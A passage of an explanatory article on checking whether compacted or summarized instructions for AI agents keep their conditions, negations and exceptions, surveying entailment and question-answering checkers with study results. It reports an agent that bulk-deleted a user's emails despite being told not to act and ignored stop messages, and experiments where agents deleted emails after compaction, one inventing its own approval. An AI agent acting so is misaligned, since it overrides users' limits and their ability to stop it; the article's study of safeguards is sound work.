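# Checking automatically whether summarized instructions keep their conditions, negations and exceptions

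## How a summary loses the conditions of an instruction

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text. When the text is a set of instructions, a person or program will act on the summary, often without seeing the original. A summary can leave out a short condition such as "unless the client has agreed" or "only after a backup" and still read well, so the reader can find the omission only by comparing the summary with the original.

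Software can make that comparison in several ways. An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. A question-answering check answers the same questions from each text and compares the answers. Rule comparison extracts structured rules from both texts and lists the differences. A general-purpose language model can also compare both texts directly.

The problem is most pressing for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the history of a task nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The user's instructions are part of the history, so they are summarized too.

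In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She said that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost the instruction.

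That explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's account, and *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) attributes it to her. Yue was not sure it was complete. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she told another user that she might have missed one, according to *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central). The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it, in a message that *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* (Hindustan Times) prints in full. The message is weak evidence that the rule was never lost, because Yue had just restated the rule in her question, and a language model could produce the same apology whether or not the rule had been lost.

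*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modeled on the incident. The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The user's message asked for deletion suggestions and included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The software allowed deletions, so this instruction was the only safeguard. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a summarizer compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then typed a phrase such as "keep going", which did not authorize any deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 compacted histories separately with each of five such phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

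No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of the 100 did afterward. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, even though the summarization prompt has a section reserved for constraints and preferences. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 distinct summaries. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13 in 100. In one of the 13, the agent generated an approval-like statement itself and then deleted an email. A perfect check on the summary would therefore remove much of this risk but not all of it, because agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context.

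### Two directions of checking

For checking, a rule is one instruction with its force (must, may or must not), its action, its conditions and its exceptions. A condition limits when the rule applies, as in "if the invoice is over $500". An exception excludes some cases, as in "except those from the legal team". The two are logically interchangeable, since "archive these except when C" means "archive these if C is false". A negation is the "not" that turns a demand into a ban. A lost condition is any condition, exception or negation in the source text that is missing from the summary. A lost rule is a whole instruction that is missing.

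The checks are based on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "every train is late" entails "the 8:15 is late", but not the reverse. One set of instructions entails another if everything the second demands, forbids or allows follows from the first. An entailment model classifies each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither.

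Entailment is directional, so there are two ways to check a summary against its source. A support check tests whether everything in the summary follows from the source, while a coverage check tests whether everything that matters in the source can be recovered from the summary. A similar distinction is familiar in research on generated text. Reiter's *Dont ignore omissions!* separates hallucinations, where a text contains something untrue, from omissions, where it leaves out something important. Software usually finds hallucinations by splitting the text into claims and testing each one. There is less agreement on how to find omissions, but one approach is to look for each item on a list of content that the text should include.

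Researchers have put far more work into hallucinations than into omissions. When Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, he got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". He adds that omissions are harder to find, because most summaries leave material out on purpose and somebody who knows the field has to decide what was essential. Omissions are easier to judge in summarized instructions, which should keep all the content of the original, as a translation should. An assistant with six rules needs all six, however short the wording gets. It is still difficult to decide how finely to divide the rules into items, and the example below depends on that decision.

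Two rates describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of summaries with a loss that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of summaries without a loss that it flags. Both are needed because a check that flags every summary has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Measuring these rates requires summaries with known faults. One way to get them is to create a planted loss, where a researcher removes a condition, rule or fact on purpose and sees whether the check flags the result.

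### Six rules and a faulty summary

Suppose a user gives an email assistant these instructions:

- R1: Archive newsletters older than 30 days, except those from the legal team.
- R2: Do not delete any email until I confirm.
- R3: Pay invoices, but ask me first if one is over $500.
- R4: Do not share my calendar outside the company unless the meeting is confirmed.
- R5: Do not mark messages as read.
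- R6: Reply in English.

Suppose the summary reads: "Archive newsletters older than 30 days. Pay invoices. Do not share the calendar outside the company. Mark messages as read. Reply in English."

It is a tidy summary, and only the last sentence is right. Take R1 first. Write N for "this is a newsletter older than 30 days", L for "it comes from the legal team" and A for "archive it". Then the two versions are:

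Source text: (N and not L) → A

Summary: N → A

Anyone who follows the summary's rule archives every old newsletter, including those that are not from the legal team, so the summary's rule entails the source's. The source's rule does not entail the summary's, because a 40-day-old newsletter from the legal team falls under the summary's rule but not the source's. Removing a requirement from the left of the arrow can only add cases to a rule, and in this sense a lost condition makes the rule stronger. The omission therefore creates a new claim about newsletters from the legal team, which a support check should catch because the source text does not support it.

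R4 works the same way. The source bans sharing while the meeting is unconfirmed, and the summary bans sharing always. "Stronger" here means that the instruction applies to more cases, not that it is more dangerous. With R1 the assistant files away something it should have left alone, while with R4 it refuses to send the calendar to a client whose meeting is already confirmed. The second mistake is probably less harmful, but the source supports neither version.

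R3 is more ambiguous. On the natural reading, "but" limits the instruction to pay, so the assistant pays small invoices straight away and asks about large ones. The two versions then give different results for a $900 invoice, and the support check should flag "Pay invoices". R3 can also be read as two separate duties, one to pay every invoice and one to ask before paying the large ones. On that reading, "Pay invoices" follows from the source, and the summary has left out a separate rule. A support check may also miss any of these three because each shortened line appears almost word for word in the source, and software that relies on shared wording is likely to pass it.

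Dropping a qualifier from a rule's condition makes the rule stronger, because it then applies in more cases, but dropping one from the required action makes it weaker. For example, if a summary shortens "reply in English and in under 100 words" to "reply in English", it demands less than the source. The summary still follows from the source, so it passes a check that tests only whether the source supports it.

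R2, the rule from Yue's inbox, is the extreme case of this, because the summary doesn't mention deletion at all. A support check tests only the sentences in the summary, so it can't detect a missing rule and would give even an empty summary a perfect score. Only a coverage check, which starts from the source text and looks for R2 in the summary, can find that the rule is gone.

The coverage check also finds R1, R3 and R4 only if its list has separate items for the content that the summary drops from each. If the list has one item per rule, the item for R1 is roughly "old newsletters go to the archive", and the summary contains that. By the logic above, the summary's stronger rule entails the duty in R1, so that duty is fully recoverable from the summary. But R1 also conveys that legal newsletters stay where they are, which is not recoverable, and the check can detect this loss only if the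 list includes it as a separate item. The same goes for "ask before paying more than $500" and "sharing is fine once the meeting is confirmed".

R5 fails in both directions because the source text contradicts "Mark messages as read" and a reader couldn't recover the ban from the summary. The summary preserves the meaning of R6, so a check that flags R6 has raised a false alarm.

| Rule | What the summary did to it | Support check | Coverage check, one item per rule | Coverage check, conditions and exceptions as separate items |
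|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, newsletters | Lost the exception for the legal team | Flags it | Misses it | Flags it |
| R2, deletion | Lost the whole rule | Misses it | Flags it | Flags it |
| R3, invoices | Lost the duty to ask above $500 | Flags it, if "but" limits the duty to pay | Misses it | Flags it |
| R4, calendar | Lost the exception for confirmed meetings | Flags it | Misses it | Flags it |
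| R5, read status | Lost the negation | Flags it as a contradiction | Flags it | Flags it |
| R6, language | Kept it | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |

The last column would make the support check redundant only if the list of items were always complete. A person or a model has to draw up that list from the source text, and if either overlooks the legal team's exception, as the summarizer did, the check against that list will pass the summary. The support check doesn't need such a list. It also catches rules that the summarizer made up, which no list drawn from the source text would contain.

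### How often summaries lose instructions

After the inbox case, Wang and colleagues made a broader measurement of what they call side constraints, which are user instructions that govern how a task should proceed without changing its goal. They wrote 15 of these, including "Never include my name in your replies or in any tool call" and a request to write every number as a word. They inserted each one into 50 long histories from each of three sources: real conversations with ChatGPT, runs of a tool-using agent, and long runs of web research. In the main setting, each history was about 100,000 tokens long, and the constraint appeared in the first user message.

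A compactor, the component that writes the replacement text, then shortened each history by a factor of 182 on average. GPT-5.4 judged each summary using a closed per-item check, in which the judge decides whether the summary contains one named rule or fact and can choose only from a fixed set of answers, here yes or no. A human annotator labeled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's answers and gave the same answer for all 50.

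The paper's main finding is that compactors retained 17% of the inserted constraints on average. It does not explain how it calculated that average, but the plain mean of the 24 results it reports, for eight compactor settings on three sources, is 17.1%. Two of the eight settings are not summarizers in the ordinary sense, and they retained almost none of the constraints. One keeps only the five most recent turns of the conversation, so it can hardly preserve anything from the first message. The other, LLMLingua-2, deletes tokens that a small classifier scores as dispensable. Without these two, the mean rises to about 23%.

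The 17% average is a poor guide to how often a particular summarizer will lose a rule, because retention varied widely. The four settings that used open-weight language models retained about 9% of constraints. The two that used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, retained about 50%, though on histories of 220,000 tokens and in fewer trials, so the comparison is loose. With the same setting, GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% of constraints in the research runs and 6.7% in the chat conversations.

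In the experiments, retention reached about 90% on 10,000-token histories from the tool-using agent and fell as histories grew. It also depended on where a constraint appeared. On 100,000-token histories from the same agent, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's compaction prompt retained 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users tend to set rules at the start, where retention was lowest. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat. With the same compactor, the words "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% when the user had not also said that the instruction covered the whole session.

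Inserted constraints are artificial, and a summarizer might reasonably drop a stray request about number words as irrelevant. So Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports and change requests for software projects), using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. This test did not include GPT-5.4-mini, so the result covers only the open-weight models and the two non-summarizing methods.

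The loss also affected the model's behavior. In a test with six of the constraints, where the model could write a reply or call a tool, it complied 31.8% of the time after compaction, compared with 27.8% when nobody had ever stated the constraint. When the researchers appended the constraint after the summary, the model complied 99.7% of the time. The separate constraint extractor they propose is based on the same principle.

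Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models and repeated compaction. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a piece of software from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. To prevent cheating, the first message contains three rules that forbid copying the original into the submission, forbid using the internet, and require an original implementation. Although the summarization prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, rising to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule cannot be recovered once it has been dropped.

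Part of that increase may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and never lost all three, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Claude also compacted far less often, about five times per run at the lowest threshold, compared with almost 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the data for the later points on the curve therefore comes from the two models that lose the most rules.

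In the second half of the study, Salle and colleagues sampled 44 real coding sessions in which a person worked with an agent and at least one compaction took place. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated, and a judge model then looked for each one in the next summary. It found that 19% were lost (24.5% according to a second judge model). Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch this file". Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that many constraints are needed only to continue correctly. In the example above, R2 and R5 are the kind of rule that is easily lost.

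Thus 17% of constraints survive in the study by Wang and colleagues, and 81% in the coding sessions. The studies differ in so many ways that the gap is not very puzzling. A little of it comes from how they define a constraint. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude the goal of the task, while more than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions are feature requirements, which are more or less the task itself. Without those, survival in the coding sessions falls from 81% to about 74%.

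The choice of summarizing model probably accounts for much more. On ProgramBench, with the same rules and summarization prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 17% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 91%, a wider spread than the gap between the two studies. Of the eight compactor settings behind the 17%, four use open-weight models with context windows of around 140,000 tokens, and two are the methods that kept practically nothing. The coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang and colleagues inserted their constraints at the very start of histories that had no particular connection to them, whereas the users in the coding sessions were talking about the work at hand. Wang and colleagues also told their judge to be strict and look for the constraint as a stated instruction, while Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint that the summary "clearly implies". Each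 study varies some of these factors within its own material, but neither tests the other's constraints with its own summarizers and judge, so how much each factor contributes to the gap is unknown.

Losing a rule does harm only if the rule applies later. In the coding sessions, half of the lost constraints never became relevant again. Among the constraints that did, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost ones and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The contrast was much sharper in the inbox experiment, most likely because an agent compiling a list of emails to delete needs only one more tool call to delete them, which it was forbidden to do.

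Both studies mainly count instructions that the summary omits entirely. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study gives a single yes or no for each constraint, so a summary that kept an instruction but dropped one of its exceptions could still get a yes. Salle and colleagues split compound instructions into their parts before judging, so an exception can count as a separate item, but they report no separate figure for exceptions or conditions. The measured rates therefore describe losses like the one in R2 far better than losses like those in R1, R3 and R4, where the summary keeps the rule but drops its limit.

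## Checking by entailment

A support check can catch a lost limit, as in R1, R3 and R4, and it usually relies on an entailment model.

The software first splits the summary into claims, often one per sentence. For each claim, it chooses a premise, the passage of the source text that the model will compare with the claim. The model returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, and the software normally keeps only the probability of entailment. It then combines the entailment probabilities into one score for the summary and flags the summary if that score falls below a threshold.

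Researchers worked out most of these steps on news articles, and some choices that suit news can hide a lost exception.

### Comparing sentence with sentence

The earliest attempts gave the model a whole article and a whole summary at once, without splitting them. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite a test in which an off-the-shelf entailment model judged summaries correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They attributed this to the standard training data for entailment models, which consists mostly of pairs of single sentences and so leaves the models bad at handling long premises.

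One example pairs a four-sentence article with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. When the entailment model received both texts whole, it gave a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary. Comparing individual sentences revealed the unsupported one.

The method they built on this, SummaC-ZS, needs no training beyond the entailment model itself. Let e(i, j) be the entailment score with source sentence i as the premise and summary sentence j as the claim. Each summary sentence keeps the best score that any source sentence gives it, and the summary's score is the average over its N sentences:

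support(j) = the largest e(i, j) over all source sentences i

score = (support(1) + support(2) + ... + support(N)) / N

In the example, the first summary sentence scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 against the four source sentences, so its support is 0.98. The best scores for the other two are 0.99 and 0.04, and the average of the three is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985.

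Whether 0.67 is low enough to flag depends on the threshold. Laban and colleagues used labeled examples to set a separate threshold for each of six collections of news summaries. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries the check flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Random flagging scores 50%. SummaC-ZS scored 72.1%, and a variant called SummaC-Conv scored 74.4%. The variant replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses the scores from all the source sentences.

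The benefit of short premises depended on the entailment model. With a model trained only on a standard set of sentence pairs, splitting the article and the summary into sentences raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC-ZS from 56.4% to 70.3%. A model also trained on fact-checking data scored 72.1% with or without splitting, and 73.1% when the premise was the whole article and the claim was one summary sentence. Later systems moved toward this last setup, though the gain was small.

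### The six rules in a sentence-by-sentence check

Entailment models are trained largely on statements, but instructions are commands, which are neither true nor false. One workaround is to rewrite the commands in both texts as statements before comparing them, for example by changing "Archive newsletters" to "The assistant must archive newsletters". The idea is reasonable, but none of the studies below tests it.

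The faulty summary from the email example has five sentences, so SummaC-ZS would give it five support scores. This table uses invented scores to show how two models might behave.

| Summary sentence | Closest rule in the source text | Score from a model that takes exceptions into account | Score from a model that relies on shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters older than 30 days. | R1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
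| Pay invoices. | R3 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Do not share the calendar outside the company. | R4 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Mark messages as read. | R5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reply in English. | R6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.77 |

R2, the ban on deleting, has no row because the summary has no sentence about deletion. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model flags the summary and the second passes it, although four of the summary's five sentences are wrong.

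The second model gives "Pay invoices" a score of 0.97 because it matches the first clause of R3 word for word. Splitting the source text into clauses would make this worse. "Pay invoices" would become a premise without its condition, and because it entails itself, even a perfect model would return a score near 1. The software should therefore never split the source text into units smaller than a whole rule with its conditions.

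The second model gives the unsupported claim "Mark messages as read" a score of only 0.03, but the four high scores outweigh it in the average. A single reversed ban lowers the average less as the summary gets longer. If one claim in N scores 0 and the others score 1, the average is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.80 for five claims and 0.95 for twenty.

Laban and colleagues tried using the lowest support score instead of the average, and balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. This is probably because entailment models make mistakes, and a single wrongly low score is then enough to flag a sound summary. Software that looks for lost conditions doesn't need to combine the scores. It can compare each claim's score with the threshold and list the claims that fail, which also shows the reader which rule to look at.

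A better model would fix the problem with shared wording, and separate scores would fix the averaging, but neither helps when the exception is in another sentence. Suppose the user had written R1 as "Archive newsletters older than 30 days. Leave anything from the legal team where it is." The first sentence entails the summary's claim, so the claim scores near 1, and taking the maximum discards the second sentence's score. The check therefore passes the summary even if the model judges both pairs correctly.

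Taking the maximum makes sense in ordinary logic, where extra premises never undo an entailment. If one sentence of the source text supports a claim, so does the whole text. But people reading instructions understand a later sentence as limiting an earlier one, so the two sentences together no longer support the unlimited rule.

SummaC-Conv uses the scores from every source sentence, but it would probably miss this too. The sentence about the legal team gives the claim a low entailment score, but so does almost every other source sentence, because most of them have nothing to do with newsletters. Entailment scores alone can't distinguish a sentence that restricts the claim from one that is irrelevant to it. Contradiction scores might help, but when Laban and colleagues tested a version of SummaC-Conv that used both, balanced accuracy with their best entailment model fell slightly, from 74.4%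 to 74.0%. They tested it on news, though, where exceptions presumably matter less than in a list of instructions.

### Giving the model a longer premise

The simplest remedy is to put the rule and its exception in the same premise. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, can do this when the source is short. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source text into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores every summary sentence against every chunk. Like SummaC-ZS, it then keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these scores. A short list of instructions fits into one chunk, so the model would get both sentences about newsletters. But if the user added the exception twenty messages after the rule in a long conversation, the two would be in different chunks, and taking the maximum would hide the exception again.

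*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) presents a model that checks each claim against a whole document. They trained it partly on synthetic documents. They took a human-written claim and had a language model split it into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document that included all of these sentences. To make an unsupported example, they had GPT-4 write the document again without one of the sentences. A model trained on such examples has to check every part of a claim and combine evidence from different places.

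That is close to what the two-sentence version of R1 requires, but in these examples a claim is unsupported because evidence is missing. When a summary drops an exception, the document contains all the evidence for the claim, but another sentence restricts it. The procedure Tang and colleagues used to build their 14,000 examples seems unlikely to produce many of this kind. The other 21,000 training examples come from a general entailment dataset and may include some. MiniCheck reads the whole document, so it could catch the exception, but it is unclear how often it does.

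Some evidence suggests that longer premises reduce false alarms. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, scored human-written summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. For each summary sentence, their software retrieved the most similar sentences from the judgment and used each one as a premise, either alone or with one or two neighboring sentences on each side. With two neighbors on each side instead of none, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for AlignScore and from 0.47 to 0.60 for MiniCheck, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 for SummaC-ZS.

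People wrote these summaries, so most of the claims are presumably sound and the higher scores are an improvement. The experiment had no faulty summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether a longer premise also helps a checker find faults.

Retrieval can leave out relevant instructions. "Leave anything from the legal team where it is" shares almost no words with "Archive newsletters older than 30 days", so a search for similar sentences could easily miss it. Giving the model the full set of instructions is safer whenever they fit. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepts 32,000 tokens, far more than most users' instructions take up.

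### How accurate current checkers are

Researchers now use SummaC and AlignScore mainly as baselines, and usually test newer checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. Language models generated most of the claims in it, and human annotators labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by its document. The topics include news, dialogue, science and healthcare, but the benchmark was not designed to test checkers on instructions.

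Two papers from late 2025 compare many checkers on versions of this benchmark. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracy, with most scores taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a cleaned version, because an earlier review found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. It also adds a twelfth dataset that requires several steps of reasoning.

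*FaithLens* reports macro-F1 instead of balanced accuracy, so the last column of the table is not directly comparable with the other two. F1 combines the share of a checker's flags that are correct with the share of faults it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy, 10 datasets (Tang and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy, 11 datasets (Bergeron and colleagues) | Macro-F1, 12 cleaned datasets (*FaithLens*) |
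|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | | |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | | |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | | 77.4% | 80.7% |
| FactCG | | | 78.2% |
| HalluGuard | | 75.7% | |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | | 76.5% | |
| FaithLens | | | 86.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | | |
| GPT-4o | | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | | 77.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | | | 86.1% |

The last four rows are general-purpose language models prompted to do the same job. Checking single claims doesn't require a large model. In the 2024 test, the smaller MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4, and a year later the larger MiniCheck matched the best general-purpose models on the leaderboard.

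The *FaithLens* figures suggest real progress since then. GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o on the same data, so the cleaned labels and the different measure can't explain the gap. FaithLens leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.3 points, a result reported by its own developers. Neither comparison includes models released in 2026.

These averages do not separate the detection rate from the false-alarm rate, but balanced accuracy fixes the difference between them. It is the average of the detection rate and 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so:

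detection rate − false-alarm rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 100%

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck flags unsupported claims at a rate 54.8 percentage points higher than sound ones. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, it catches about 65% of unsupported ones, and if it wrongly flags 30%, it catches about 85%.

These rates are per claim, and a summary contains several claims, so a checker with a seemingly acceptable rate can still flag many correct summaries. Suppose a summary reproduces six rules correctly, and the checker has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%.

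Scores also vary widely between types of text, which the averages don't show. In Bergeron and colleagues' comparison, no checker scored above 60.9% on a dataset of answers to questions written by experts. Poor labels may partly explain this, since several checkers score much higher on the cleaned version of the dataset. Still, a checker that scores 77% on average could do much worse on instructions.

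Breaking sentences into smaller claims seems to make little difference to accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested eight checkers with and without this step and found no consistent gain, and in the *FaithLens* comparison it changed no score by more than half a point. Splitting can still help locate a fault when one summary sentence contains several rules, but the claims have to keep their conditions. If the software turns "share the calendar once the meeting is confirmed" into "share the calendar", it will flag a fault that the summary does not contain.

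### Tests with negation

Bans are common in instructions, so a checker that handles "not" badly would be of little use. Mujahid and colleagues come closest to testing how checkers handle negation. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to keep them faithful to the source. One way was to add logically equivalent negations, such as changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive". They then scored the original and rewritten summaries with six checkers.

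On the court judgments, MiniCheck's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 after the negation rewrite but stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 after the other six rewrites. AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to 0.22. If the rewritten summaries mean the same as the originals, such a check would often raise false alarms when a summary rephrases a rule as a ban.

But many of the negated summaries probably don't mean the same as the originals. Mujahid and colleagues ran a separate entailment model on the rewrites, and it classified between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original summary, depending on the dataset. For the other rewrites, the figure was at most 5.2%. They argue that this was to be expected, because a rewrite can spread a negation over several sentences and keep the overall meaning.

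The printed example does not support this. The original summary says that one type of software learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewritten version says that it does not, so the rewritten sentence should get a low score. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from false alarms and how much from correctly detected changes in meaning.

Another of the seven rewrites shortened the summaries. GPT-4o was told not to omit anything, but in the printed example, a summary of a science-fiction story, it dropped several details, including the rotten grass mats that the prisoners sit on. MiniCheck's average score for the story summaries fell only from 0.56 to 0.53. A support check should behave this way, because the remaining statements are still true.

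Results for planted errors also may not carry over to errors that summarizers make on their own. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, tested the smaller MiniCheck on sentences cut off at various points. Its F1 for unfaithful text was 72.9% when a language model had edited the error into a sound summary, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, but only 33.3% when the error had arisen naturally. Part of the gap may come from the mix of examples, because F1 tends to fall when faults are rare, and the edited set contained equal numbers of faulty and sound texts. MiniCheck was also not designed for unfinished sentences. Still, a checker tested by deleting exceptions from good summaries will probably do worse in actual use.

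None of these studies tests whether a checker flags an instruction after an "except" or an "unless" is removed from it, so the detection rate for losses like those in R1, R3 and R4 is unknown. The published accuracy figures cover all kinds of unsupported claims, and those that repeat the source text almost word for word are probably among the harder ones to detect.

### A weak result on clinical summaries

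A study of medical text shows that an entailment check can perform badly when it is poorly set up. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small entailment model then scored each summary sentence, using the whole trial record as the premise, and Williams averaged the scores for each summary.

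One annotator rated 51 of the summaries for faithfulness on six scales from 1 to 3. Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average rating of 1.55, where 3 means none. The entailment scores did not correlate with this rating (r = −0.058, p = 0.686), but they correlated weakly with the annotator's ratings overall (r = 0.304, p = 0.030).

With only 51 summaries, the estimate is imprecise. Williams does not give a confidence interval for the correlation with unsupported claims, but the method he uses for his other intervals gives a range of about −0.33 to 0.22. The data are compatible with a weak relationship in the right direction, but not a strong one.

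If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, an entailment model should label the claim "neither" and give it a low entailment score. Williams argues instead that entailment measures whether a claim is consistent with the record, not whether it comes from the record, so a plausible invention can get a normal score. But scoring such an invention as high as a supported claim is an error by the model, not how entailment is supposed to work.

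The setup is a more likely explanation. Laban and colleagues had already found that entailment models trained on sentence pairs do poorly with long premises, and Williams used a small model with a whole record as the premise. The three summarizers' average entailment scores were between 0.16 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably flag most of the summaries, good or bad. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single invented sentence, while the annotator could mark down the whole summary for it. The study gives good reason not to trust an untested entailment score, but it does not show that a current checker such as MiniCheck or FaithLens would fail the same way.

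### Running the check in reverse

An entailment model can also check coverage if the two texts swap roles, with the summary as the premise and each rule from the source text as a claim. The whole summary is usually short enough to serve as the premise, so the software doesn't need to select a passage.

The main gain of the reversed check is that it flags R2, which nothing in the summary entails. R1 is less predictable. A model could reasonably pass it because the summary's stronger rule entails the duty in R1, but another might flag it because the summary never mentions the legal team. R4 is uncertain in the same way, and so is R3 if the model gives most weight to its first clause.

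Writing each limit as a claim of its own removes the doubt:

- The assistant must leave newsletters from the legal team out of the archive.
- The assistant must ask before it pays an invoice over $500.
- The assistant may share the calendar outside the company once the meeting is confirmed.

The summary entails none of these, so a competent model should flag all three. This also solves the problem of exceptions stated in a separate sentence, because each exception gets its own check.

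If the software reverses the check on everything in the source text, it will raise many needless flags. The news articles in one of Laban and colleagues' test sets have 33 sentences on average, and news summaries usually have three or fewer. Most of an article's sentences would fail the reversed check, even though a news summary is supposed to leave most of them out. Users' messages also contain greetings, reasons and background. If someone writes "I'm traveling on Friday, so reply in English and keep it short", the summary can drop the trip without harm.

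Canceled instructions also cause needless flags. A user may ban all deletions on Monday and lift the ban on Tuesday. A good summary leaves the ban out, but the reversed check flags it as missing unless the software detects that the ban no longer applies.

An entailment check can also raise false alarms over wording. Suppose the source says "Do not email Dana, Priya or Tom" and the summary says "Do not email the finance team". If those three work in finance, the summary still bans emailing them, but the model can't infer that from the summary alone.

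Most of these needless flags disappear if the software tests only a list of the instructions still in force, with their conditions and exceptions written out as separate claims. A user could write this list for six rules in a few minutes, but a language model would have to write it for an agent's history of 100,000 tokens, and it might overlook an exception.

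## Checking by asking and answering questions

A question-answering check usually has five steps:

1. Select something to ask about, such as a noun phrase or a whole rule.
2. Write a question about it.
3. Answer the question twice, once using only the source text and once using only the summary.
4. Compare the two answers.
5. Combine the results into a score, or list the questions whose answers differ.

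What the check measures depends on which text the questions are written from. Questions written from the summary can only cover what the summary contains, so they check support. If the source text gives a different answer, or none, it doesn't support the summary. Questions written from the source text can also cover what the summary left out, so they check coverage.

### From QAGS to QAFactEval

Researchers developed these checks mainly on news summaries. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presented an early support check called QAGS. The software selects ten named entities and noun phrases from the summary, and one model writes questions with these as the answers. The software discards questions that the summary doesn't answer and keeps the 20 most probable of the rest. A second model then answers each question by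 copying a span of words, first from the article and then from the summary. FEQA, also from 2020, works similarly, according to the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021).

QAGS compares two answers by the words they share, using a measure that is also called F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in one answer + words in the other)

Identical answers score 1 and answers with no word in common score 0. The summary's score is the average over all the questions.

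Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, covered both directions. Their precision score is a support check like QAGS, and their recall score is a coverage check:

precision = sum of F1(answer from the source text, answer from the summary) / number of questions, for questions written from the summary

recall = sum of W(q) × (1 − u(q)) / sum of W(q), for questions written from the source text

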